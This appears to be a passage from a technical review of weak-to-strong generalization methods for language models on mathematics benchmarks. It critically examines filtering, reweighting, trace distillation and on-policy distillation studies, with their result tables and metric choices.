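| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 48.36 | 62.39 | 71.11 | 72.94 | 75.66 |
| MATH, DeepSeek | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

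The paper's main text gives the naive score for Llama 3 on MATH as 18.2%, but the appendix gives 27.2%. Only 27.2% is consistent with the reported PGR of 36.17%, since a score of 18.2% would put the student below its supervisor, with a PGR of about −60%. The main text also gives the first-stage score as 34.0%, but the reported PGR is consistent only with the appendix's 34.4%.

The full method scored 5 to 10.6 points higher than naive weak fine-tuning, and the first stage alone produced at least four fifths of that gain in every row. These results come from the best of many threshold settings, apparently chosen by test score, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

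PGR gives a different ranking from the raw gains:

| | PGR, naive | PGR, best | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 7.19% | 120.50% | 6.30 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 36.17% | 121.28% | 8.0 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 51.39% | 90.04% | 10.55 |
| MATH, DeepSeek | 65.85% | 126.83% | 5.0 |

The DeepSeek student gained the most on GSM8K, but its performance gap recovered (PGR) rose the least. PGR measures improvement as a share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the same gain raises it less when the gap is larger. The DeepSeek student's supervisor was 27 points below the ceiling, while the Llama 3 supervisor was less than 6 points below.

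Shi and colleagues don't report how well the students performed before weak training. This matters most for Llama 3 70B, because Yang and colleagues found in preliminary tests that a few examples in the prompt brought the same model close to its best on both datasets. Some of the gain over the naive student may therefore come from ability the model already had, which naive training suppressed and training on the better data preserved.

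### What a stricter threshold costs

Label accuracy rose steadily with the threshold. The student's score did not:

| Threshold | GSM8K, Llama 3 | MATH, Llama 3 | GSM8K, DeepSeek | MATH, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive) | 75.20 | 27.2 | 62.39 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 79.37 | 27.2 | 68.68 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.51 | 29.8 | 70.96 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 30.0 | 69.74 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 31.4 | 70.35 | 15.8 |
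| 70% | 80.28 | 34.4 | 71.11 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 33.2 | 69.14 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.13 | 32.6 | 68.38 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.16 | 22.6 | 67.55 | not reported |

With Llama 3 on MATH, PGR rose to 112.77% at a threshold of 70%, then fell to −12.77% at 100%, where the student scored below its supervisor. Most of that fall came when the threshold went from nine matching solutions out of ten to all ten, which lowered the student's accuracy by 10 points, or 50 test questions.

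If the filter demands ten out of ten, a problem that the supervisor solves 80% of the time would pass only about one time in ten, while one it solves 98% of the time would usually pass. The remaining problems are therefore mostly easy. The average difficulty of the MATH training questions, on the dataset's scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.48 without a filter to 2.66 at the strictest threshold. The mix of subjects also changed, with counting and probability falling from 10.79% of the questions to 4.31%.

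Shi and colleagues conclude that strict filtering hurts because it removes hard and varied questions. They connect this to the theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan by treating the kept questions as labelled by the teacher and the dropped questions as unlabelled. A stricter threshold lowers the teacher's error rate on the kept questions. But the student can apply what it has learned to the dropped questions only if they resemble the kept ones, and strict filtering keeps the easy questions and drops the hard ones.

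This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A stricter threshold also leaves less data, and the researchers didn't run a comparison that dropped questions at random until the set was equally small. The sharp fall at 100% could therefore come from easy questions, too few questions, or both. The researchers also didn't measure how closely the easy and hard problems resemble each other, which is the quantity that matters in the theory.

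The best threshold also depends on the supervisor. With DeepSeek as the supervisor on MATH, the best threshold was 30%, the loosest tried, and every threshold from 60% upwards did worse than no filter. DeepSeek 7B Chat solves only about one MATH test problem in nine, so it probably rarely gives the same answer seven times out of ten. Prasad and colleagues had seen a similar loss when their stricter filter left too few examples.

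Someone without the correct answers wouldn't know which threshold to pick. A threshold of 70%, the best in the other three settings, would have slightly lowered DeepSeek's score on MATH. A threshold of 40% or 50% would have beaten naive training in all four settings. So a moderate filter seems to help without precise tuning, though we can tell that 40% counts as moderate only after seeing the results. Shi and colleagues leave automatic selection of the threshold to future work.

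On GSM8K, a 30% threshold raised the Llama 3 student from 75.20% to 79.37%, most of the first stage's total gain. This is hard to attribute to filtering. A supervisor that solves three quarters of the test problems should rarely give fewer than three matching answers out of ten, so the threshold can't have removed much of the data. The filtered sets also used the most frequent of ten answers as labels, whereas naive training seems to have used the supervisor's solutions as they came. Majority answers are usually more accurate than single ones, but they can't be the whole explanation, because on MATH the same threshold left the Llama 3 student exactly at its naive score. A run with majority answers and no threshold would have shown how much the majority answers contributed.

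### What the second stage adds

The second stage is meant to bring the hard questions back, and it partly does. The average difficulty of the MATH questions recovers to about 3, below the original 3.48.

The effect on accuracy is less uniform. Shi and colleagues describe a consistent improvement across all thresholds, and for every first threshold they tried, at least one second threshold did raise the score. But they tried four to six second thresholds each time. Their appendix lists 60 combinations, and 40 of them beat the first stage alone:

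| | Combinations tried | Better than stage one | Worse than stage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| MATH, DeepSeek | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 15 | 4 | 11 |

On GSM8K, the second stage clearly tended to help. On MATH with Llama 3, it usually hurt, and its best score of 35.2% beat the first stage's 34.4% by only four questions. The sampling error on such a score is about two points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

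The filter on the student's own answers does seem necessary. In a test with Llama 3 on GSM8K, the researchers added back all the student's answers to the dropped questions without checking its confidence:

| First threshold | Stage one only | Stage two, filtered (best) | Stage two, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99 | 80.89 | 78.31 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 81.50 | 78.84 |
| 70% | 80.28 | 81.19 | 80.28 |
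| 80% | 80.06 | 80.74 | 79.59 |

The unfiltered answers lowered the score in three cases and left it unchanged in the fourth, so training on hard questions with unreliable answers was apparently worse than leaving the hard questions out. Even the worst of the four filtered runs beat the unfiltered run in every case, by about one to nineteen test questions. The advantage of filtering therefore doesn't depend on the filtered column showing the best of four thresholds while the unfiltered column shows a single run.

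In a third round, the DeepSeek student from the second stage answered the remaining questions. The best of three thresholds gave similarly small gains, from 72.94% to 73.77% on GSM8K and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH. The other two thresholds lowered the score on both datasets.

The method helped less with classification. Shi and colleagues tried it with models from Alibaba's Qwen family, measuring confidence by the probability the supervisor gave its label. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the method raised the larger student's score from 88.6% with naive training to 89.7%. On PAWS, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, the best setting raised the smaller student's score by 0.07 points, and the strictest lowered it by half a point. Shi and colleagues suspect that the results were weaker because this measure of confidence is cruder.

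### Training on bare answers

To find out whether the reasoning traces matter, Shi and colleagues repeated naive weak fine-tuning with bare answers:

| GSM8K | With traces | Bare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 74.80 | 14.60 |
| Student | 75.20 | 13.64 |
| Strong ceiling | 80.36 | 30.93 |
| PGR | 7.19% | −5.87% |

The student trained on bare answers did slightly worse than its supervisor, by about 13 questions, although it had 16 points of room to improve.

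The MATH results of this experiment are unusable as printed. The paper lists the same floor and ceiling for bare answers on MATH as on GSM8K, 14.6% and 30.93%. A score of 30.93% isn't possible on a test of 500 problems, so someone probably copied the GSM8K values across. With those values and the student's reported 11.4%, PGR would be −19.6%, but the paper gives −31.8%. The caption also attributes the whole experiment to DeepSeek models, but the scores with traces exactly match the Llama 3 scores elsewhere in the paper. The version in the conference proceedings has the same discrepancies.

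Shi and colleagues conclude from the GSM8K figures that reasoning traces are essential. A trace shows the student how to break a problem into steps. Even a wrong solution usually contains some correct steps, while a wrong answer without a trace gives the student nothing useful to learn.

The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. Without written steps, the supervisor's accuracy drops from about 75% to about 15%, so the student trains on mostly wrong labels. Training on the supervisor's reasoned solutions with the steps deleted would separate the two effects, because the remaining answers would be as accurate as before. The student would still have to answer without writing out steps, and the ceiling of 30.93% indicates how much of a strong model's ability depends on writing them.

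### Asking the same question in different words

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) used repeated answers before Shi and colleagues did. Guo and Yang varied the question instead of sampling several solutions to the same one. For GSM8K, GPT-4o rewrote each problem several times without changing its meaning, and the weak supervisor answered every version. For multiple-choice questions, they shuffled the options.

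They measured the supervisor's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of the versions that received a given answer, and the sum runs over all the different answers. Identical answers give an entropy of 0. Five versions answered 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5% have shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives 1.05 with natural logarithms. Five different answers would give 1.61. The filter keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy.

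Their other method, reweighting, keeps every question but makes the more frequent answers count for more. An answer with share p gets the weight

exp(p / 0.2) / Σ exp(p′ / 0.2)

where the sum runs over all the different answers to that question, with shares p′. In the example, the answers 5% and 10% each get a weight of 0.42 and the lone 2% gets 0.16. Training then multiplies the loss on each solution by its weight. A question on which the supervisor always agrees with itself gets a weight of 1, so reweighting also favours questions that the supervisor finds easy, but it never excludes the others altogether.

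The GSM8K results, in per cent, are for students trained on all the rewritten versions that each method uses:

| Supervisor and student | Weak floor | Naive | Filter | Reweighting | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 12.6 |

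These scores are extremely low, even for the time. Llama2-7b had reached 33.81% as a supervisor in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Guo and Yang fine-tuned it on about half as much data, but the main reason for the difference is probably their prompt, which put the number on the first line and a brief explanation on the second. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the explanation came too late to help with the answer, and this was in effect another test on bare answers.

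A filter that keeps half the questions can't help much when the supervisor gets so few right. If Llama2-7B answers about 6% of the questions correctly and all of those land in the kept half, about 88% of the kept labels are still wrong. Entropy did separate better labels from worse ones, since accuracy fell as entropy rose on all four datasets in the study.

The largest effect is in the last row, where reweighting beat naive training by 3.2 points, or 42 questions, and beat the supervisor. Its PGR rose from −243% to 85%. These figures are so extreme because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was one point, or about 13 questions. With Llama2-7B as supervisor, the changes were at most 1.2 points and in one case slightly negative. The methods did better on multiple choice. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, the filter raised Llama2-13B's accuracy from 44.4% to 50.0%, just below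 its ceiling of 50.9%.

Neither method needs access to a model's internal workings. Guo and Yang therefore suggest that people's judgements could go through the same procedure, though asking an expert the same question five times would be expensive.

### Letting the student rewrite the answers

Filtering and reweighting change which weak answers the student learns from, but not the answers themselves. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Alice*, consider this too passive. In their method, the supervisor supplies an answer and a statement of its uncertainty. The student uses these as a demonstration to write its own answer, then trains on that answer.

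In the earlier problem about John's roommates, if the supervisor answers 15 but marks the answer as uncertain, that may prompt the student to check the working, find the missing "twice" and write a solution that ends in 25. A filter would at best have discarded the question. Rewriting can keep hard questions in the training set, whereas Shi and colleagues needed a second stage to do that.

The supervisor's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its accuracy, especially when it makes a consistent mistake with full confidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested stated confidence as a filter on mathematics problems, with four pairs of supervisor and student from the Qwen3 family. In all four pairs, choosing the problems on which the supervisor claimed the most confidence produced a worse student than choosing at random, though only by 0.1 to 0.9 points. *Alice* uses stated confidence as a hint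 rather than a filter, so an inaccurate statement may do less damage.

It is also hard to tell what the supervisor contributed. A student that rewrites every answer could improve mainly by learning from its own solutions, as Llama2-70b did when Gemma-2b supervised it. To show that the supervisor's uncertainty helped, an experiment would need to compare the method with a student that rewrites the answers without seeing that uncertainty, and with one that solves the problems without the supervisor.

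### Predicting which answers to trust

The remaining approach is to train a model to recognise when an answer is reliable. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) applied this to the strong student in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They argue that if the student already knows the answer to a question, a weak label can only do harm.

They first gave the strong model questions with known answers, from a set of school science exams called ARC, and recorded which ones it got right. They then trained the same model to predict this from the question alone. The result is an estimate, written P(IK), of the probability that "I know" the answer. When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions:

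new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of labels in the batch

The average gives more weight to questions that the model represents similarly, and it includes the student's own answers to questions it can already answer. The adjustment lets reliable labels influence unreliable ones for similar questions.

Lang, Huang and Li trained students only on yes-or-no versions of language tasks. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor and Qwen-14B as student, their method raised PGR on SciQ from 44.79% with naive training to 70.83%. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues reached 59.38%. Removing the P(IK) step reduced performance more than removing the label adjustment.

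Mathematics is used only to test whether P(IK) transfers to a new kind of question. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't. Guessing gives 50%. After training on ARC, the predictor reached 89.34% on SciQ, 79.02% on reading comprehension and 47.73% on GSM8K, so learning to predict its own success on science exams didn't help the model do so on word problems. This result doesn't support the paper's claim that P(IK) generalises from science questions to mathematics. Training on GSM8K itself raised the AUROC to 69.27%, but that requires correct answers to the same kind of problem, which weak-to-strong training assumes are unavailable.

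Easier mathematics seems to be a better source of training data than science exams. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the probability that the supervisor's final answer is right, rather than to assess the student's knowledge. Its input is the supervisor's internal state at the last word of a solution. They trained it on MATH, using the correct answers, and applied it to Omni-MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, where its AUROC was 0.83. Of the answers it rated most likely to be right, 69% were correct.

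They then trained students on the selected problems by reinforcement learning, where a student tries a problem repeatedly and training reinforces the attempts that reach the labelled answer. The test was AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The table compares several ways of choosing the training problems, in per cent:

| Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Random | Token probability | Stated confidence | Learned score | True answers |
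|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

Token probability is the probability the supervisor assigned to the words of its own answer. Filtering by it worked better than random selection in two pairs and worse in the other two. The comparison didn't include self-consistency, which is a different measure, so these results don't directly contradict Shi and colleagues.

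The learned score did best of the weak methods in every pair and came within about a point of training on the true answers. PGR measures recovery from the weak floor, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure it from the untrained student's score. On their scale, the learned score recovers between 89% and 92.5% of the gain from true answers. But a random selection of weak labels already recovers between 72.5% and 84.7%, even when the supervisor solves fewer than one AIME problem in twenty, which leaves little for any filter to add. The learned score beat random selection by 2.4 points for the smaller student and by 0.6 or 0.7 for the larger one, on a competition whose exams have only 15 problems each.

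## Learning from the long reasoning traces of smaller models

Most of the supervisors described so far wrote solutions of a few lines. Reinforcement learning has led many newer models to write much longer ones. A small model trained this way still gets many problems wrong, but a larger model without that training may learn a better way of working from its traces. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning on such traces is enough for this.

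### Copying a small model's reasoning

All the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and the general-purpose 14B and 32B models. The supervisors had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters and came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on MATH. The students had not been trained this way.

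The supervisor generated one reasoning trace of at most 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) for each MATH training question of difficulty 3 to 5. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the student on all the traces, which is called naive weak fine-tuning, and another copy only on the traces whose final answer matched the reference answer.

One problem in the paper shows how a student can learn from a supervisor that makes mistakes. The task is to find the last digit of the number of sequences of up to ten sets, where each set contains only whole numbers from 1 to 10 and includes everything in the set before it. In a sequence of n sets, each number can first appear in any of the n sets or in none, so there are (n + 1)^10 sequences of that length, and the total is 2^10 + 3^10 + … + 11^10. The small supervisor worked this out, but then wrote that 5^10 ends in 0, and so answered 0 instead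 of 5. The untrained student used the wrong formula, 3^10, and answered 9. After weak training, the student used the supervisor's structured approach without the arithmetic error and got the right answer. Its solution grew from 307 tokens to 984, close to the supervisor's 1,038.

The students generally wrote longer solutions after training on the traces. On a set of competition problems, the untrained students averaged 600 to 883 tokens, while students trained on a 1.5B supervisor's traces averaged 1,374 to 1,559. The same students after reinforcement learning averaged only 1,003 to 1,122, so length alone doesn't explain good scores.

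### Where the 94% comes from

Yuan and colleagues measure success by the reasoning gap recovered, which resembles PGR but has a different ceiling. Instead of a student fine-tuned on correct solutions, they use the same student after reinforcement learning:

reasoning gap recovered = (weakly trained student − supervisor) / (student after reinforcement learning − supervisor)

Each term is a test score. On MATH500, the 1.5B supervisor scored 59.0% and the 7B student reached 80.2% after reinforcement learning, a gap of 21.2 points. Training on all the traces brought the student to 71.2%, which recovered 12.2 points, or 57.55% of the gap. Training only on traces with correct answers brought it to 79.0%, which recovered 94.34% of the gap.

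In the abstract of the March 2026 conference version, Yuan and colleagues report recovering close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. The introduction gives the figure as 94.34%, which is the result for correct traces only and therefore depends on having the right answer to every training question. Without the answers, the same supervisor and student recover about 58%.

The value of the answers varied greatly with the supervisor. These are the MATH500 scores, in per cent:

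| Student and supervisor | Supervisor | Untrained student | All traces | Correct traces only | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| Math-7B, 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 14B, 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| 14B, 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| 32B, 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 82.2 |

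Removing the wrong traces added 17.2 points with the 0.5B supervisor and 0.2 points, or one question, with the 14B supervisor. Without this step, the student trained on the 0.5B supervisor's traces scored lower than it had before training. Known answers therefore helped most when the supervisor was weakest, which is the situation weak-to-strong training is meant for.

The last two rows also fit the word "weak" only loosely. Yuan and colleagues call a supervisor weak if it is smaller than the student, less accurate, or both. The 7B supervisor is half the size of its student but scores 15.6 points higher than the student did before training, so in terms of accuracy this is ordinary distillation from a better model. The 0.5B and 1.5B supervisors are the better test of weak-to-strong training because they scored below their students on MATH500.

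The metric is also least informative in the last row. The supervisor was only 1.6 points, or eight questions, below the ceiling, so beating it by 3 points gave the student a reasoning gap recovered of 187.5%. Repeating an experiment can easily move a score by that much. For the 14B student and 7B supervisor, the paper gives the score with all traces as 80.0% in one table and 78.8% in another, a difference of six questions.

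Even the students trained on all traces benefited indirectly from known answers. Their supervisors had learned to reason by reinforcement learning on MATH, where a program checked their answers against reference answers. The supervisors had probably practised on many of the questions they later answered for the students, because the researchers used the same selection of training questions as the SimpleRL-Zoo work. Burns and colleagues also trained their supervisors on correct labels, but had them label the half of the data they had not been trained on.

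### Results on other tests

The pattern on MATH500 mostly held on three other tests of mathematics and science. OlympiadBench has 675 olympiad-level problems, Minerva has undergraduate questions from MIT courses, and AMC is a 2023 school competition with 40 problems. For the Math-7B student and the 1.5B supervisor, the scores were:

| | Supervisor | Untrained student | All traces | Correct traces only | Student after reinforcement learning |
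|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 20.7 | 25.6 | 34.8 | 39.3 | 42.4 |
| Minerva | 21.3 | 13.6 | 37.5 | 39.7 | 38.2 |
| AMC | 27.5 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Training on all traces recovered 58% of the reasoning gap on MATH500, the lowest share among the four benchmarks. The other three ranged from 65% on OlympiadBench to 96% on Minerva. When trained only on correct traces, the student scored above the reinforcement learning ceiling on Minerva and AMC. The AMC result is weak evidence, because the student led by two questions and each model answered each question only once.

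Yuan and colleagues also report that training on the correct traces took one twenty-fifth of the time of reinforcement learning on the student and gave 2.92% better performance. The 2.92% is a relative gain in the average score over five tests, or about 1.4 points. The weakly trained student scored below the reinforcement-learning student on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Its higher average came mainly from AMC and from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The time saving is probably real for someone who already has a suitable small model, but it seems to leave out the time spent on reinforcement learning for the supervisor, which came ready-trained.

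The researchers also fine-tuned the students on LIMO, a curated set of high-quality reasoning traces. The Math-7B student then scored 70.4% on MATH500, slightly below the 71.2% it reached when trained on all of the 1.5B supervisor's traces. But the two training sets contain different questions, and the supervisor's questions come from the same source as the test, so it is hard to conclude that weak traces are as good as curated ones.

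### What makes a useful supervisor

Yuan and colleagues then compared supervisors with and without reinforcement learning, training students on all the traces from each. Among supervisors without it, going from 1.5B to 32B parameters made no meaningful difference to the Math-7B student. In most cases, the 1.5B supervisor with reinforcement learning produced a better student than the 32B one without it:

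| | Score of 1.5B supervisor, with reinforcement learning | Score of its student | Score of 32B supervisor, without | Score of its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.0 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| Minerva | 21.3 | 37.5 | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| AMC | 27.5 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 |

They conclude that a supervisor's reasoning ability matters more than its size or accuracy. The Minerva and AMC rows support this, since the less accurate supervisor produced the better student on both. In another experiment, students learned a good deal even from traces with wrong final answers, which also suggests the form of the reasoning is useful in itself.

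The comparison shows that reinforcement learning made the supervisors more useful, but it doesn't show why. Training on MATH probably changed the length and layout of their solutions, and also made them more accurate on the questions they later answered for the students. The supervisors' accuracy on Minerva or AMC can't rule out this greater accuracy as the cause, because the students never saw their answers to the questions in those benchmarks. A better test would compare the students of the two supervisors after matching the supervisors' accuracy on the training questions.

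The finding about size has a similar weakness. Without reinforcement learning, the 32B model was no more accurate on MATH500 (60.4%) than the 14B model (62.2%), so there was less reason to expect students to benefit from its size.

Among supervisors trained with reinforcement learning, larger ones helped more, up to a point. For the 32B student on MATH500, replacing the 1.5B supervisor with the 7B one improved performance by 11.4%, and moving to a 32B supervisor added only 0.4%. Yuan and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns and recommend weak supervisors as the more economical choice. But the supervisors' own scores also levelled off, rising from 59.0% at 1.5B to 77.8% at 7B, then only to 80.6% at 14B. The student may have stopped improving because its supervisors had nearly stopped improving at MATH, in which case better traces could still have helped it.

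### Weak and strong data at equal cost

A supervisor's size matters in another way, because small models are cheaper to run. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked which model should write the training data if the computing budget is fixed. A model with P parameters needs about 2P calculations for each token it writes. If two models write solutions of the same length, then for the same cost:

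solutions from the small model = solutions from the large model × (large model's parameters / small model's parameters)

The researchers used Google's Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. The small model could write three solutions with the compute the large model needed for one, so they compared 3 solutions per problem from the small model with 1 from the large model at a low compute budget, and 30 with 10 at a high one. In the main experiments, they kept only the solutions whose final answer matched the reference.

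Suppose the small model solves a problem 20% of the time and the large model solves it 30% of the time. Three attempts by the small model include at least one correct solution 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), compared with 30% for one attempt by the large model. The small model also produces 0.6 correct solutions on average, and the large one 0.3. At the high budget, both models almost always find at least one correct solution, but the small model still produces twice as many correct solutions.

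Bansal and colleagues measured these two effects as coverage, which is pass@k on the training questions, and diversity, the average number of different correct solutions per problem. They also measured the false-positive rate, the share of kept solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Relative to the 27B data, the 9B data had:

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, low budget | 11% higher | 8% higher |
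| Coverage, high budget | 6% higher | 1% higher |
| Diversity, low budget | 86% higher | 134% higher |
| Diversity, high budget | 125% higher | 158% higher |
| False-positive rate | 7% higher | 2% higher |

One of the false positives concerns the probability that the numbers on three dice multiply to 180. The only possibility is 5, 6 and 6, which can fall in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. The model gave the numbers as 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18, and then listed only three of their six possible orders. The two errors cancelled out, so its final answer was also 1/72.

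The researchers estimated the false-positive rates in the table by reading 50 solutions from each model. A difference of 7 percentage points would be only three or four solutions, but ratings of 500 solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, showed a similar trend.

Despite the extra faulty reasoning in the 9B model's solutions, the 27B student scored higher after training on them than after training on its own. The relative gains were 5.8% at the low budget and 4.3% at the high budget on MATH, and 1.2% and 1.5% on GSM8K. (On a score of 40%, a relative gain of 5.8% would be 2.3 points.) The faulty traces didn't seem to make the students' reasoning worse. When Gemini 1.5 Pro checked it, students trained on the small model's solutions had false-positive rates as good as the others'.

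On Functional MATH, a variant of the same benchmark, the advantage almost disappeared for the 27B student.

These gains don't translate into PGR because they are measured against the strong student trained on its own correct solutions, a more demanding baseline than the weak supervisor or the untrained student. Bansal and colleagues say they aim to improve the strong model beyond its existing abilities rather than recover those abilities with weak data.

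The 9B data's advantage came from its quantity. With one solution per problem from each model, the 9B data produced worse students than the 27B data. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who also took one solution per question from each model and found that Llama2-70b learned far more from its own solutions than from Gemma-2b's. Further tests on MATH indicate that the training data needs both coverage and diversity. Students did best when trained on all the correct solutions from 30 attempts per problem, worse with only one of those correct solutions per problem, and worst when the small model had made only one attempt per problem.

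### When nobody knows the answers

Generating more solutions is an advantage only if a filter removes the wrong ones. In the example above, the small model's three attempts produce an average of 2.4 wrong solutions, compared with 0.7 for the large model's single attempt. Without a filter, the student would train on these wrong solutions too.

Bansal and colleagues tested this on MATH at the high budget. More than 65% of the unfiltered solutions from both Gemma models were wrong, and students trained on the 27B model's data now did slightly better. Filtering with a language model judge cut the share of wrong solutions to about 25%, but the 27B data remained slightly better. This second comparison wasn't quite even because, to keep costs comparable, the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the 9B solutions and the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the 27B ones. Neither judge was one of the two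 Gemma models, so the test doesn't show what a weak supervisor could achieve by checking its own solutions.

The result was different when Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro wrote the solutions and the Gemma models were the students. At August 2024 prices, Flash could write 35 solutions for the cost of one from Pro. When the solutions were filtered using known answers, the Flash data gave relative gains of 10.9% to 31.6% over the Pro data. It also did better with no filter and with a judge as the filter. Between 40% and 48% of the unfiltered solutions were wrong, a lower share than with Gemma. But two of the three students did better on 5 unfiltered Flash solutions per problem than on 35, probably because the larger set contained many more wrong ones. This is distillation, not weak-to-strong training, but it suggests that cheap data can be useful without being filtered by known answers if the model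 writing it is accurate enough.

The filters from the earlier sections could in principle replace the reference answers here. Self-consistency would suit the design of Bansal and colleagues particularly well, because the small model already writes up to 30 solutions to each problem. But much of the gain in coverage comes from problems that the small model solves only once or twice in many attempts, and a filter that keeps only the most frequent answer would remove those solutions.

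### Transferring what reinforcement learning changed

Copying traces also has a drawback that better filtering can't remove. A trace mixes what the small model learned from reinforcement learning with all its other habits and limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer only what the small model learned from reinforcement learning.

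Feng and colleagues start from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and the teacher supplies a probability for each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets guidance on its own reasoning instead of copying someone else's text, but it still learns to imitate the teacher. They show that this can make a stronger student worse. R1-Distill-7B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME papers, but fell to about 50% after on-policy distillation from JustRL-1.5B, which scores 51.3%.

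Direct on-policy distillation uses two versions of the small model, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after. For each token that the student might write next, it calculates

reward = log(probability after) − log(probability before)

The reward is positive if reinforcement learning made the small model more likely to write that token in that place, and negative if it made the token less likely.

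Suppose the next word in a solution could be "check" or "therefore". Reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of "check" from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowered that of "therefore" from 0.4 to 0.3. The small model is still more likely to write "therefore", and a student that imitated it would learn to do the same. The direct method gives "check" a reward of 0.69 and "therefore" a reward of −0.29, so it pushes the student towards "check".

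The justification comes from the mathematics behind DPO, whose loss contains the same kind of ratio. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible result then satisfies

probability after = probability before × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z depends only on the problem. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

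log(probability after / probability before) = reward / β − log Z

For two solutions to the same problem, the one with the higher reward therefore has the higher ratio. The pair of small models contains the reward signal in this form, and nobody has to recalculate it. In the ideal version of the method, the student's new probability is proportional to

student's old probability × (small model's probability after / small model's probability before)^(1/α)

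where α sets how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. If the student in the example began with 0.2 for "check" and 0.5 for "therefore", and the other words kept their probabilities in the small model, then with α at 1 the student's new probabilities would be about 0.37 and 0.35.

This derivation is more a motivation for the method than a proof. Real reinforcement learning rarely reaches the best possible result, and when Feng and colleagues trained small models themselves, they set the penalty in the formula to zero. The method used in practice also rewards each token only for its own ratio, ignoring its effect on later tokens, and uses only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each point.

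The main experiments used R1-Distill-1.5B as the earlier small model and JustRL-1.5B as the later one. The researchers averaged each AIME score over 32 attempts per problem:

| | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (direct transfer) | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
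| R1-Distill-7B (direct transfer) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (direct transfer) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

All three students improved and beat the small model, JustRL-1.5B. Qwen3-1.7B gained the most on AIME 2024, 10 points, but it had started slightly below JustRL-1.5B, so it wasn't a stronger student by that measure. The gains of 5.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 points for R1-Distill-7B are clearer evidence that a weaker model can help a stronger one, because both students had started above JustRL-1.5B. These gains are measured from each student's score before training, whereas PGR can be positive even when training lowers that score. However, the results rest on few problems, since each year's AIME has only 30.

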